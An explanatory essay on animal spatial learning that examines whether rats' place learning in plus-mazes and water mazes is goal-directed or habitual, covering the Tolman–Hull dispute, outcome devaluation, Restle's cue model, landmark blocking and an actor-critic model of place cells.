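# Why place learning need not mean goal-directed behaviour

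## The plus-maze and the two distinctions drawn from it

Place learning is learning to go to a particular location, usually with the help of distant landmarks, rather than to repeat a particular movement. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s in the plus-maze, which has four arms joined in a cross. Suppose an experimenter always starts a hungry rat at the end of the south arm and puts food at the end of the west arm. The rat runs north to the junction, turns left and eats. After a week or so it rarely makes a mistake, and the experimenter starts it from the north arm for the first time. The rat now reaches the junction heading south. If it learned to go to the west side of the room, it turns right and ends up where the food used to be. If it learned to turn left, it enters the east arm, where it has never found food.

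Experimenters call this unrewarded run a probe trial. A rat that goes west has used a place strategy, choosing the same location in the room whatever the starting point. A rat that goes east has used a response strategy, making the same bodily turn wherever that turn leads. The two strategies produce identical behaviour during training and differ only when the rat begins from the new starting point. They also differ in spatial frame. "The west side of the room" is an allocentric description, which refers to the surroundings, while "to my left" is an egocentric description, which refers to the animal's own body. Leising and Blaisdell, in *Associative Basis of Landmark Learning and Integration in Vertebrates*, define allocentric coding as encoding distances and directions among objects in external space, and egocentric coding as encoding the relation between the animal and the things around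 it.

The probe trial shows which frame of reference governed the rat's choice, but not whether an expectation of food played any part in it. It therefore doesn't establish that a rat that went west did so because it knew where the food was and wanted it. Researchers who study lever pressing address this second question with their own tests, which distinguish goal-directed action from habit. Many writers have nevertheless treated that distinction as the same as the one between place and response learning, for reasons that go back to the dispute in which the maze served as a test.

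### What Tolman and Hull disagreed about

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull explained learning in terms of links between stimuli and responses. According to the historical review *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), his theory held that a stimulus comes to trigger a response when making that response in its presence reduces a drive such as hunger. Hull called the strength of the link habit strength, and he proposed that the likelihood of a response depends on both habit strength and current drive. Food strengthens the link but is not part of it. Once the link has been strengthened, the sight or feel of the junction is enough to produce the turn.

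Edward Tolman thought this left out most of what a rat learns. He held that an animal learns how the things in its surroundings relate to one another, including what leads to what, and uses the resulting expectations to work out what to do. From 1948 he called the larger structures of such knowledge cognitive maps. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish admitted that the early statements of the theory were "rough and vague" and presented their new series of experiments as a way to make them more precise.

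Tolman's theory combined a claim about spatial knowledge, that the rat knows the layout of the room, with a claim about motivation, that it acts on an expectation of food. Hull's followers held that the rat learns a bodily turn, and that this learning involves no expectation. A maze that shows whether rats repeat a turn or return to a location can test only the spatial claim in each theory. The result bears on the other claim only if the two have to go together, and in the 1940s neither side had a way of checking whether they do.

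### Three tasks in one maze

Tolman's group considered three things a rat might learn when it finds food in a maze. It might learn to prefer a path with certain features, such as a pattern of knotholes. It might learn to turn right at the choice point. Or it might learn to orient towards the food's location, say under the window and to the left of the radiator. Honzik's earlier work had suggested that rats make poor use of cues inside the maze, so the group set the first possibility aside and designed two tasks to compare the others.

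In both tasks the rat started sometimes from the north and sometimes from the south. In the place task the food stayed in one arm, so the rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the response task the experimenters moved the food between the east and west arms so that the same turn always reached it. Varying the start kept a rat from mastering the place task by always turning the same way, or the response task by always going to the same side of the room.

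Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published the comparison as *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (1946). *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that the criterion was ten errorless trials in a row. Every rat in the place group reached it, but only three of the eight rats in the response group did so within 72 trials. Tolman's group concluded that rats can learn either way, but that heading for the goal is a "simpler and more primitive" habit for them than a fixed right turn. They assumed, as was common at the time, that whatever an animal learns faster is more natural to it.

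The difference between the groups was large, though the groups were small. It is much less clear what this difference shows about expectation. A disposition to orient towards the window is still a disposition to respond to a stimulus, which Hull's theory allows. The place task also did not rule out stimulus-response learning in general. Packard, in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, writes that response learning would be ineffective here because the required turn changes with the start. That is true of a single fixed turn, but the rats had rewarded practice from both starts, and the view from the south differs from the view from the north. A rat could in principle have learned to turn left at one view and right at the other, without expecting food in either case.

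Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews raised a different objection in 1949. Whether a rat approaches the junction from the north or the south, it must head west to reach the west arm, so it could solve the task by learning a direction instead of a place. To separate the two, as Whyte recounts, they moved a T-maze among four positions in the room, trained each rat from two of them, and arranged seven groups for which the place, the direction, the turn or some combination of these stayed constant. The rats for which only the place stayed constant made significantly more errors than all the others, and the groups with a constant direction made the fewest. Skinner and colleagues found much the same in 2003 when they shifted the maze sideways between trials. They suspected that the rats failed because the two start points in the shifted maze looked too much alike. When they rotated the maze instead,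 rats learned the place problem as fast as the others.

A heading and a location are both allocentric, so the objection does not undermine the contrast with bodily turns. However, an animal that chooses west on the probe trial may have learned to head west without knowing where the food is.

The third task, which researchers now call the dual-solution task, is the one in the opening example. Start and food stay fixed during training, so either strategy succeeds, and a probe trial then shows which one the rat has used. Accounts of its origin differ. *Place vs. Response Learning* credits Blodgett, a former doctoral student of Tolman's, and McCutchan (1948). They trained rats in uniform surroundings with a single landmark outside the maze, a ten-inch reflective disc. For the probe, they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room instead of starting the rats from a new arm. A rat steering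 by the disc should have switched arms. Most of the rats kept making the turn they had practised, and Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that the response disposition was stronger, at least in these conditions.

Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*, trace the probe from the opposite arm to *Studies in spatial learning. V. Response learning vs. place learning* (1947), which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published a year before Blodgett and McCutchan's paper. Packard also credits Tolman's group with early evidence of place learning in rats that had always started from one point. Most likely, Tolman's laboratory contributed the opposite start, Blodgett's contributed the deliberate competition between two solutions that would each have been enough, and later experimenters combined them. The version with the opposite start is standard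 today.

Experimenters had a good reason to drop the moving disc. As *Place vs. Response Learning* points out, a rat that follows one landmark may have learned only to run towards it, which is a stimulus-response habit. The usual remedy is to fill the room with many objects so that the rat can build a map, but this does not show that the rat has built one, or that its choice depends on wanting food.

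Through the 1950s other laboratories ran these tasks and got conflicting results. Rats tended to use the place strategy in rooms full of visible objects and the response strategy in bare rooms. Trials thirty seconds apart helped place learning, while gaps of fifteen minutes or more helped response learning. The amount of training also mattered. In an experiment by Packard and McGaugh (1996), most untreated rats went to the old location on a probe after one week of training but repeated the old turn after two. Frank Restle had already drawn a general conclusion in a 1957 review, writing that there is "nothing in the nature of a rat" that makes it a learner of either sort, and that a rat will use whatever relevant cues the situation provides. Most researchers accepted this and moved on, but Restle's answer concerned cues and did not resolve the part of the dispute about expectation.

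### Goals and habits at the lever

Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested expectation directly, without a spatial task. They trained hungry rats to press a lever and gave them two types of food pellet, one that pressing produced and one that arrived regardless of pressing. Away from the lever, they then made one type undesirable by pairing its consumption with illness. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that if a rat presses because it knows that pressing produces a particular type of pellet, then making that type undesirable should reduce pressing more than making the free type undesirable. Adams and Dickinson found this difference when they returned the lever.

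Every rat had been made ill by one of the pellets, and the groups differed only in whether it was the pellet they had worked for. Hull's theory predicts that a sick or well-fed animal will do less of everything because its drive is lower, but a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference between these groups. Neither can a link that holds no information about which food followed the press.

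The definitions now in general use come from tests of this kind, called outcome devaluation. Researchers lower the value of the reward away from the task, by pairing it with illness or letting the animal eat its fill of that particular food, and then see whether the behaviour changes. Behaviour is goal-directed when it depends on both the animal's knowledge that the action produces a certain outcome and the current value of that outcome to the animal. A stimulus-response habit is behaviour that a stimulus triggers because reward followed that behaviour in the past, regardless of the outcome's current value.

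The test has to take place with no reward available, which experimenters call testing in extinction. If Adams and Dickinson had left the pellets in the machine, a rat with a pure habit would have pressed the lever, received a pellet it now found disgusting, and pressed less the next time, because the consequence would have weakened the link between lever and press. After a few presses, its behaviour would have looked goal-directed. Without pellets, as Kosaki and colleagues explain, the spoiled food never follows the response and so cannot weaken the link. Any drop in responding must then come from what the animal already expects. Because animals also stop responding when nothing arrives, experimenters keep unrewarded tests short and compare the results with those from animals whose reward kept its value.

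A second kind of test, the contingency test, changes the relation between action and outcome but not the outcome's value. In one version, the experimenter starts delivering the reward just as often when the animal doesn't press. Food still sometimes follows a press, but pressing no longer makes it more likely. An animal that tracks the effects of its actions should then press less often. Goal-directed behaviour should pass both contingency and devaluation tests.

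Watching an animal does not reveal whether its behaviour is an action or a habit. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the same activity can be either, depending on the training that produced it. Rats with long training at the lever tend to keep pressing for a food after it has been devalued. He attributed this not to the number of repetitions but to the rat pressing so steadily that it no longer experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Consistent with this, a schedule that keeps the correlation low from the start produces habits after limited training. Khamassi and Humphries (2012), in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, add that behaviour can be classified safely only after the animal has gone through the unrewarded test.

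### The four combinations

The probe trial shows which spatial frame a rat's choice follows, and devaluation shows whether the expected outcome controls that choice. An experimenter can use both tests on the same rat, with four possible results. The table gives these results for the rat trained to run from south to west.

| Combination | What produces the choice | Probe from the north | Probe after the food loses its value |
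|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed place | The rat expects food in the west and wants it | Goes west | No longer favours the west |
| Habitual place | The recognised place triggers a movement towards the west | Goes west | Still goes west |
| Goal-directed response | The rat expects food from a left turn and wants it | Goes east | No longer favours the left turn |
| Habitual response | Arrival at the junction triggers a left turn | Goes east | Still goes east |

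On the ordinary probe, the first two rows give the same result, and so do the last two. A westward choice is therefore equally good evidence for a goal-directed place strategy and for a place habit, which is a habit triggered by recognising a place. For a place habit to send the rat west from a start it has never used, the place must trigger movement in a direction set by the room, such as "towards the window". A habit of turning left on recognising the junction would send the rat east.

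A response such as turning left can be goal-directed, even though it is usually thought of as routine. A driver who takes the second left because it leads to the bakery, and drives past that turn when the bakery is shut, fits the definition without any mental map of the town.

Khamassi and Humphries give the most explicit argument that these two distinctions are separate, calling them "orthogonal". The distinction between place and response concerns the type of information the animal relies on, and the distinction between goal and habit concerns how the animal uses it. They explain this in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. In reinforcement learning, a learner in state *s* takes an action *a* and reaches a new state *s′*, perhaps with a reward. A model-free learner stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state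 and corrects it after every step by the prediction error, the gap between the value it expected and what followed. It chooses by comparing only these stored values. A model-based learner also stores a table *T*(*s′*, *a*, *s*) of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Before acting, it can use this table to value each action by its predicted results.

Daw and colleagues had proposed in 2005 that habits are model-free and goal-directed actions are model-based. Devaluation shows why this proposal is attractive. If the pellets make the rat ill in its home cage, the model-free value of heading west at the junction stays high, because only further runs that end in bad food could lower it. A model-based learner predicts that west leads to pellets and uses their new, lower value, so its preference for west drops at once.

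The definition of a state doesn't restrict what a state can be. If it is a location that the animal recognises by landmarks, a model-free learner will store a value for each movement at that location. This is a place habit, which modellers call a place-recognition-triggered response. A state can also be a cue. Khamassi and Humphries imagine two states at a single location, one with a light on and one with it off, with food available only when the light is on. A learner that knew how these states follow one another could plan with cues alone, using no map. (They count steering by a visible cue as a response strategy, which is a wider use of the term than "making the same turn".) They predict that place and response strategies should both be sensitive to changes in value or contingency under model-based control, and that neither should be under model-free control. They also assign the two controllers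 to different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, but the argument for independence does not depend on the anatomy.

This seems hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible, since it follows from the definitions and anyone can build a working example of each kind of learner. But it cannot establish whether living rats learn in all four ways listed in the table, or how often they learn in each way.

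### The case for a single distinction

Many researchers have written as though the two distinctions were the same. Leising and Blaisdell, for example, describe the place strategy as goal-directed and the response strategy as habitual in a passing sentence about training. Tolman had distinguished a narrow strip-map, which gets the animal from one point to another but fails when a route is blocked, from a comprehensive map, which lets it adjust. Leising and Blaisdell think he was trying to capture the difference between habitual and goal-directed behaviour in space.

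Kosaki and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether place and response strategies formally correspond to goal-directed and habitual processes, and they remark that surprisingly few people had investigated it. They combined the opposite-arm probe with devaluation in a single experiment. Place choices fell after devaluation, and they concluded from this that the strategies do correspond to those processes.

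The distinction between place and response is easily equated with the one between action and habit, partly because they share a history. Both come from the argument between the followers of Tolman and Hull, the first through work with mazes and the second through work with levers, and in each pair the first term was Tolman's and the second Hull's. The two also seem to change together, since with more training rats in a plus-maze tend to shift from place to response, and rats at a lever tend to shift from action to habit. Yet the conditions that researchers have identified for the two shifts are not obviously the same. The balance between place and response depends heavily on what the rat can see outside the maze, and it is hard to see why a poster on the wall should affect whether a rat still cares about the value of its food. Dickinson does not mention landmarks in his explanation of the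 shift at the lever.

Independence and correspondence could both be true, because independence is a claim about what the terms mean and correspondence is a claim about how rats behave. Rats' place choices might nearly always be goal-directed even though the idea of a place choice doesn't require it. Independence is therefore compatible with any number of goal-directed place choices. But if experimenters reliably found a group of rats that kept choosing the west from a new starting point after the food had lost its value, that would count against correspondence.

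## How distant landmarks can act as a stimulus

In the stimulus-response (S-R) theory of learning that Hull defended, a rat can learn to approach a window just as it can learn to turn left at a junction, because both link a stimulus to a response. A rat that has learned to approach a window beyond the west arm of a maze could therefore run to that arm from a new starting point, even though it has to make a different turn. Many psychologists in the 1940s thought this behaviour defeated S-R theory, but that follows only if the stimulus must lie inside the maze or the rat's own body, and S-R theorists saw no reason to accept this.

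### Why S-R theory came to stand for bodily turns

The association between S-R theory and bodily turns goes back to John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism. In 1907 he reported that rats surgically deprived of sight, hearing, smell or touch ran a miniature Hampton Court maze as well as intact rats did, and he concluded that the feel of each movement triggers the next. A year later he and Harvey Carr trained rats to run down a straight alley, then halved its length and put food at the new end. As Leising and Blaisdell recount, the rats ignored the food and ran nose-first into the wall. McGregor (2020) points out in *What Can We Learn About Navigation From Associative Learning?* that Watson had also seen rats use cues outside the maze but had played this down.

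Other psychologists gave such cues a larger role well before the plus-maze dispute. Tryon (1939) hypothesised that sights, sounds, smells, textures and the feel of movement can all serve as "signs" to which conditioning attaches the correct movements. Defenders of S-R theory later explained place learning in the same way, which, as McGregor notes, meant giving the feel of movement a smaller role. Kenneth Spence, Hull's close ally, went further, arguing in 1950 that nothing in Hull's mathematical definition of habit strength required the link to end in a response. He could imagine links between one stimulus and another, though he thought that most learning joined stimuli to responses.

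An early shortcut experiment by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish shows how easily a landmark can be interpreted as a stimulus. They trained rats on a single roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. Thirty-six per cent of the rats took the path that led most directly to where the food had been, and the experimenters concluded that the rats had learned its location. However, the only light in the room was a five-watt bulb six inches behind the goal box. According to Williams (1974), in *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue*, critics replied that the rats had simply run towards the light. In a similar test in 1948, Kendler and Gasser hung a strong light above the junction, where it could not draw a rat towards any one path, and only 5.6 per cent of their rats chose the shortest path.

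The two experiments used different mazes, so the comparison is loose. Tolman's group also replied, reasonably, that a rat cannot orient itself in a room without some cue. But when the only cue is a bulb next to the food, a rat could find the food either by using a map or by approaching the light.

### Restle's analysis of relevant cues

Restle's argument in his 1957 review depends on treating landmarks as stimuli. He used a mathematical model of discrimination learning that he had published in 1955. Trabasso's 1959 thesis, *A Test of the Hypothesis of Additivity-of-Cues in a Two-Choice Discrimination Learning*, which Restle supervised, sets out the equations.

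The model treats the animal's situation as a set of cues, any features the animal can learn to respond to differently. A cue is relevant if the animal can use it to predict where or how it will get the reward, and irrelevant if it is uncorrelated with reward. In Tolman's place task, where the food stayed in one arm and the start varied, the window is relevant because the food always lies on the same side of it. The feel of a right turn is irrelevant because a right turn leads to food from only one of the two starts. In the response task, the window is irrelevant and the feel of the turn is relevant.

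Two changes take place on every trial. A fixed share of the relevant cues that do not yet favour the correct response come to favour it. The same share of the irrelevant cues that still influence the animal lose their influence, a process that Restle called adaptation. He wrote this share as θ and made one bold simplifying assumption about it, that it equals the proportion of relevant cues in the problem:

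θ = *r* / (*r* + *i*)

Here *r* is the number of relevant cues and *i* the number of irrelevant ones. The probability of a correct choice is then the proportion of still-active cues that favour the correct response. An untrained rat chooses at random, so on the first trial half of the cues favour each side. By trial *n*, a relevant cue favours the correct response with probability 1 − ½(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹. Of the irrelevant cues, a fraction (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ is still active, and on average half of these favour the correct side by chance. Adding the two kinds together and dividing by the number of active cues gives

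*p*(*n*) = [*r*(1 − ½(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹) + ½*i*(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹] / [*r* + *i*(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹]

Dividing top and bottom by *r* + *i* reduces this to

*p*(*n*) = 1 − ½(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ / [θ + (1 − θ)ⁿ]

The whole learning curve therefore depends on θ, the share of cues that are relevant. The formula has no term for whether the task is a place task or a response task.

Suppose a rat can tell apart 100 cues, of which 24 come from objects in the room, 12 from its own turn, and 64 predict nothing in either task. The experimenter then hangs a curtain round the maze, hiding 20 of the 24 room cues.

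| Illustrative case | Relevant cues | All cues | θ | Correct on trial 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place task, open room | 24 | 100 | 0.24 | 99% |
| Response task, open room | 12 | 100 | 0.12 | 78% |
| Place task, curtained room | 4 | 80 | 0.05 | 54% |
| Response task, curtained room | 12 | 80 | 0.15 | 88% |

The curtain reverses which of the two tasks is easier, though nothing about the rat has changed. It also makes the response task a little easier, because the objects it hides can no longer mislead the rat. *Place vs. Response Learning* reports that Chang and Gold found the corresponding effect in 2004, when adding visual cues outside the maze slowed rats down in a response task.

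If the start and the food both stay fixed, as in the training stage of the dual-solution task, the room cues and the turn cues are all relevant. In the open room θ is then 36/100, the sum of the 0.24 and 0.12 for the separate tasks. Restle had checked this additivity only after the fact, against published data from rats in T-mazes. Trabasso designed an experiment to test it in people. Sixteen volunteers in each group saw rows of letters in capitals or lower case and answered X or O. The case of the letter A gave the right answer in one group, the case of the letter E gave it in another, and in a third group either letter would do. The third group was right 90 per cent of the time after about 28 trials. The group with A alone needed 128 trials, and the group with E alone had reached only about 73 per cent by then. With one method of estimating θ, adding the values for the single letters predicted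 0.075 for the third group, and the observed value was 0.070. A second method gave different values, which suggests that people's learning curves did not quite have the shape the equation requires, so the additivity looks sounder than the exact curve.

According to Williams, Restle also ranked the room cues that help place learning, putting the rats' home cages first, then windows and other objects in a well-lit room, and then differences in lighting. In Tolman's 1946 comparison of the two tasks, the position of the cages distinguished one side of the maze from the other, so the group trained on the place task had an especially strong relevant cue. That group's fast learning may have been due more to the position of the cages than to the nature of rats.

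In this model, food only determines which response a cue comes to favour. After that, nothing in *r*, *i* or θ represents what the rat ate, so spoiling the food in the home cage would not change *p*(*n*). But someone who sided with Tolman could keep every equation and say that the cues become linked to an expectation of food in the west, which leads the rat to go there. The predicted learning curve would be the same. Restle's analysis explains why place learning is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, and it is compatible with either account of motivation.

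### Beacon, direction, configuration and map

Restle counted room cues but did not specify how a rat uses them. A rat that chooses the west arm could be using at least four kinds of information, some of which require it to know much more than others.

The simplest such stimulus is a beacon, a single visible object at or near the goal that the rat approaches. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, whose 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* revived Tolman's idea of maps, agreed with S-R theorists that approaching a beacon does not count as using a map. They grouped it with learned turns in what they called the taxon system, which works by ordinary association and depends on reinforcement.

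A compass direction, such as west, is a heading fixed by the surroundings. Distant landmarks are good cues for such a heading because their bearing hardly changes as a rat moves about a small maze. A rat that heads west does not need to remember how far away the food is.

A configuration is an arrangement of landmarks that the rat recognises as a whole, such as a door to the left of a window with a lamp between them. S-R theorists could also account for this. Gulliksen and Wolfle proposed in 1938 that an animal choosing between black and white learns one response to "black on the left, white on the right" and another to the reverse arrangement. A rat could likewise learn a separate response to its view of the room from each approach to the junction.

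A map is the most demanding way to navigate by landmarks. It stores the distances and directions among the landmarks and the goal, so the animal can work out a course from an unfamiliar position and can still find the goal when any one landmark is missing. O'Keefe and Nadel called the system that builds such maps the locale system and proposed that it learns through exploration and doesn't need reward.

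Suppose a rat has learned to run from the south to food in the west arm. The room contains many objects, including a lamp against the west wall. The table shows which arm the rat should choose after each of three changes.

| What the rat steers by | Start moved to the north | Lamp moved to the east wall | Maze slid west until the east arm ends where the food was |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp as a beacon | West | East | West |
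| A direction set by the other objects | West | West | West |
| A configuration that includes the lamp | West, if the rat recognises the arrangement from the new side | Uncertain, since the arrangement has changed | West, if the arrangement still looks familiar |
| A location in a map | West | West | East |

The standard probe from the opposite arm can produce a westward choice in every row. Sliding the maze is a better test because it separates a fixed location from everything else. Blodgett's and Skinner's groups had used this method on dry land.

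Whyte extended this work to water in Darlene Skinner's laboratory. She trained 33 rats in a flooded T-maze to swim from a constant start to a hidden platform, which was always to the left for some rats and always to the right for others. After 16 trials and again after 64, she moved the maze and gave a probe without the platform. For one group she slid the maze sideways, so that only a rat heading for the old location would change its turn. For a second group she rotated it 90 degrees, so that rats could no longer use direction but could still follow either the old location or the old turn. A third group had the usual probe, with a start from the opposite side. For a fourth she combined the slide with the opposite start, so that a rat following a direction would choose one arm and a rat following either the old turn or the old location would choose the other. Rats used direction and response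 (turn) strategies more often than place strategies. In a second experiment she moved the maze between two positions during training. Rats had trouble learning a fixed location when she slid the maze, but succeeded when she rotated it.

This fits Skinner's earlier suspicion about start points that look alike, but that explanation doesn't favour the idea that rats use a map. A rat that learns a separate turn for each view needs the views to differ, and so does a rat with a map, because it must first work out where it is on the map.

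Derek Hamilton and colleagues found a similar preference for direction in the Morris water maze, a round pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. Rats learn within a few trials to swim almost straight to the platform from any point on the edge, and psychologists often cite this as the clearest case of place learning. In 2007 Hamilton's group trained rats this way, removed the platform, and moved the pool so that the platform's old location in the room lay in the opposite quadrant of the pool. Whyte reports that the rats swam in the direction that training had rewarded, not to the old location, and searched at the right distance from the wall. Hamilton's group concluded that distant landmarks supply the direction and the wall supplies the distance.

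*The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*, a review, offers a different reading, in which rats may locate the platform mainly by the wall and use the room only to tell one part of a symmetrical pool from another. On either reading, the rats were not swimming to a point in the room, though they can do so under some conditions. When Hamilton's group made the wall transparent in 2008, rats preferred the platform's old location in the room, although the group found a year later that this preference soon fades. According to the same review, adult rats also learn a location in the room if training separates the platform's position from the pool's edge and the experimenters make that edge as inconspicuous as possible, for instance by filling the pool to the brim. Young rats swim in a learned direction from about 20 days after birth, but to a location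 in the room only from about 26 days.

There is less evidence on whether animals use landmarks as a single configuration or one by one. In experiments that Leising and Blaisdell review, Marcia Spetch and colleagues trained pigeons to find food at the centre of a square formed by four distinct landmarks, then moved the landmarks further apart. Individual pigeons searched at the trained distance and direction from one or two of the landmarks, not in the middle of the larger square, where they would have searched if they had learned to go to the middle. They had apparently stored a separate relation to each of these landmarks, which takes less spatial knowledge than a configuration and much less than a map.

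The best evidence for something map-like comes from animals that combine landmarks they have never seen together. Chamizo, Rodrigo and Mackintosh (2006) trained rats to find a platform using two sets of landmarks on separate occasions. For one group, the two sets shared a landmark. In a test with a new mixture that left out the shared landmark, this group searched more accurately than a group whose sets had no landmark in common. Leising and Blaisdell take this as evidence that animals can build complex maps by joining simple associations that share an element. McGregor likewise regards the result as consistent with a chain of associations. A link from each landmark to a movement would not easily explain it, because the shared landmark was absent at the test and could not have directly prompted any movement.

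In the ordinary plus-maze, direction seems the most likely of the four readings when the room is well furnished. A beacon is also a serious possibility whenever one object stands out near the goal. Most writers have had location in a map in mind, but the experiments with shifted mazes give that reading the weakest support.

### Competition between landmarks

If landmarks work as ordinary stimuli, they should also compete with one another. The standard demonstration of such competition is blocking. An experimenter first pairs signal A with an outcome until the animal has learned the relation, then presents A together with a new signal X before the same outcome. When the animal later meets X alone, it responds weakly, although X has preceded the outcome many times. The usual explanation is that A already predicted the outcome, so X added no new information.

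Rescorla and Wagner gave this explanation its best-known mathematical form in 1972. If *V* is the strength of a signal's association, each trial changes the strength of X by

Δ*V*(X) = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the signals present, and α and β set the speed of learning. If λ is 1 and A has already reached 0.9, A and X together can gain only 0.1 more. If the animal has never met A, they can gain the full 1.

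O'Keefe and Nadel's theory predicted the opposite for maps. A new landmark in a familiar room creates a mismatch between the room and the animal's map. The animal should then explore and add the landmark to its map, no matter how well the old landmarks already guided it. Evidence of blocking between landmarks therefore counts against the locale system as O'Keefe and Nadel described it.

Rodrigo and colleagues found such blocking in 1997. They hung landmarks around a Morris pool and trained one group of rats with three of them, A, B and C, before training all the rats with A, B, C and a fourth landmark, X. Control rats had either trained with all four landmarks from the start or begun with a different set. When tested with A, B and C, both groups did equally well. When tested with A, B and X, the rats that had begun with A, B and C were significantly worse than the controls at finding the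 right quadrant. In 2005 Rodrigo, Arall and Chamizo repeated the procedure but changed the platform's position relative to the landmarks when they added X. The blocking disappeared, as expected if the old landmarks no longer predicted where the platform was.

Landmarks also show overshadowing, in which a cue gains less control over behaviour because the animal learned about it alongside a better one. In 1995 Spetch trained pigeons and people to find a hidden goal on a touchscreen. A landmark at an intermediate distance from the goal guided their search less well if a nearer one had been present in training, even though its own distance was the same. Leising, Garlick and Blaisdell found a similar effect in 2007 and tested whether the birds did worse only because a landmark on its own looked unfamiliar. Adding a new landmark to a control display did not impair their search, so a simple change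 in appearance probably doesn't explain the effect.

These results are also hard to reconcile with Restle's model, in which every relevant cue gains control over behaviour at the rate θ, and θ rises when more relevant cues are present. A landmark should therefore gain control faster when other relevant landmarks are present, and it should gain control just as well when the animal has already learned to solve the problem using another landmark. Restle was right to treat landmarks as cues, but the later results require a rule in which how much an animal learns about each cue depends on what the other cues already predict.

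In *Place versus response learning revisited*, Gibson and Shettleworth (2005) tested whether a landmark can compete with a bodily turn. They trained rats with place and response cues together in a radial maze, which has several arms leading out from a central platform, then rearranged the maze to test each cue separately. The well-trained rats showed strong learning of both kinds, as one would expect if separate systems learn in parallel. But in three further blocking experiments, rats that had learned the response first learned less about the place.

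Place and response learning can occur in parallel and still compete. If place and response cues start with equal strength, each may gain enough to guide a choice when the other is missing, but if the response has already been trained for a long time, place cues can gain little. This interference suggests that the turn and the landmarks feed into a shared process at some stage, which would be surprising if place learning depended on a separate mapping system unaffected by what other systems have learned.

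Landmarks close to a goal often fail to block or overshadow learning about the shape of an enclosure, for example that food lies in a corner with a long wall on the left. Ken Cheng had suggested in 1986 that animals learn shape in a geometric module closed to other spatial information, and these failures fit his proposal. Miller and Shettleworth (2007), in *Learning About Environmental Geometry*, show that a model in which cues compete can produce them too. In their model, an animal chooses a corner according to the combined strength of all the cues there. A conspicuous landmark competes with the shape of the corner for strength, but it also brings the animal to the correct corner more often, where the shape is paired with reward. The second effect can cancel or even outweigh the first. Failure to find blocking is therefore weak evidence for a separate module, but the competitive account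 is also harder to refute because it can explain both blocking and its absence.

Blocking leaves open whether place learning fits S-R theory, because it doesn't specify what the landmark becomes linked to. In Rescorla and Wagner's equation, *V* can be the strength of a link from a landmark to either a movement or an outcome, and the arithmetic is the same. Rodrigo's experiment suggests a link that does not end in a movement. Leising and Blaisdell report that the experimenters placed the rats on the platform to learn about the landmarks. The rats made no swimming response there that reward could strengthen, so they presumably learned where the landmarks were relative to the platform.

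Suppose the sight of a window triggers a westward run in one rat and reminds another of the food pellets. Both rats could learn at the same speed, show the same blocking and choose the same arm after every change to the landmarks. These results would therefore not show whether a rat's choice depends on how much it values the platform or the food. As McGregor points out, that requires a devaluation test.

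## How a recognised place can trigger a movement

In the Morris water maze, a rat has to find a hidden platform in a pool, and the experimenter releases it from a different point on the edge each time. It may have to swim north on one trial and south-west on the next, so a single link between a landmark and a movement cannot guide it to the platform from every starting point. The rat could still solve the problem by habit alone if it learned a separate direction for each part of the pool. It would need a way to recognise each part and to learn the right direction in parts far from the platform, where it is never rewarded.

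In a 1997 conference paper, *Hippocampal Model of Rat Spatial Abilities Using Temporal Difference Learning*, Foster, Morris and Dayan proposed a mechanism for both. In their model, the rat recognises places through place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Their firing depends on where the rat is and carries no information about which way the platform lies. Foster and colleagues saw this as one of the main conceptual problems in explaining navigation, and they drew on reinforcement learning to solve it.

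They used an actor-critic, a model-free method with two components. The critic estimates how good each location is, and the actor stores how strongly the rat prefers each direction of movement at each location. Both are sets of connection weights from the place cells.

### From place cells to a choice of direction

Each simulated place cell *i* has a preferred location *s*ᵢ. When the rat is at position *p*, the cell's activity is

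*f*ᵢ(*p*) = exp(−|*p* − *s*ᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here |*p* − *s*ᵢ| is the distance between the rat and the cell's preferred location, and σ sets the width of the region in which the cell is active. Activity is 1 at the centre of that region and falls smoothly in all directions. Foster and colleagues set σ to 0.1 in a simulated pool one metre across, so a cell's activity drops to about 0.61 ten centimetres from the centre and to about 0.01 at thirty centimetres.

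The critic's estimate of the value of a location is a weighted sum of these activities:

*V*(*p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*p*)

After each move from *p* to a new position *p′*, the model computes a prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*p′*) − *V*(*p*)

The reward *r* is 1 for a move onto the platform and 0 for every other move. The discount factor γ, which Foster and colleagues set to 0.99, makes reward count for slightly less the further away it is. They also fixed the value of the platform itself at zero, so that the total reward for reaching it is exactly 1. A positive δ means that the move turned out better than the critic's estimate for the place the rat has just left. The critic then corrects that estimate by changing each weight in proportion to the error and to the activity of the cell:

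Δ*w*ᵢ ∝ δ *f*ᵢ(*p*)

If all the weights start at zero, δ is zero on every move until the simulated rat happens to hit the platform. That move produces an error of 1, which raises the value of the place just before the platform. On a later trial, a move into that place produces a positive error without any reward, because *V*(*p′*) is now higher than *V*(*p*). Value spreads outwards over repeated trials. For a rat that swims straight to the platform, a location ten moves away would settle at 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and one fifty moves away at about 0.61. The value function therefore comes to rise towards the platform from all parts of the pool.

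The actor has eight action cells, each of which stands for movement in one direction. Their activity is also a weighted sum:

*a*ⱼ(*p*) = Σ *q*ⱼᵢ *f*ᵢ(*p*)

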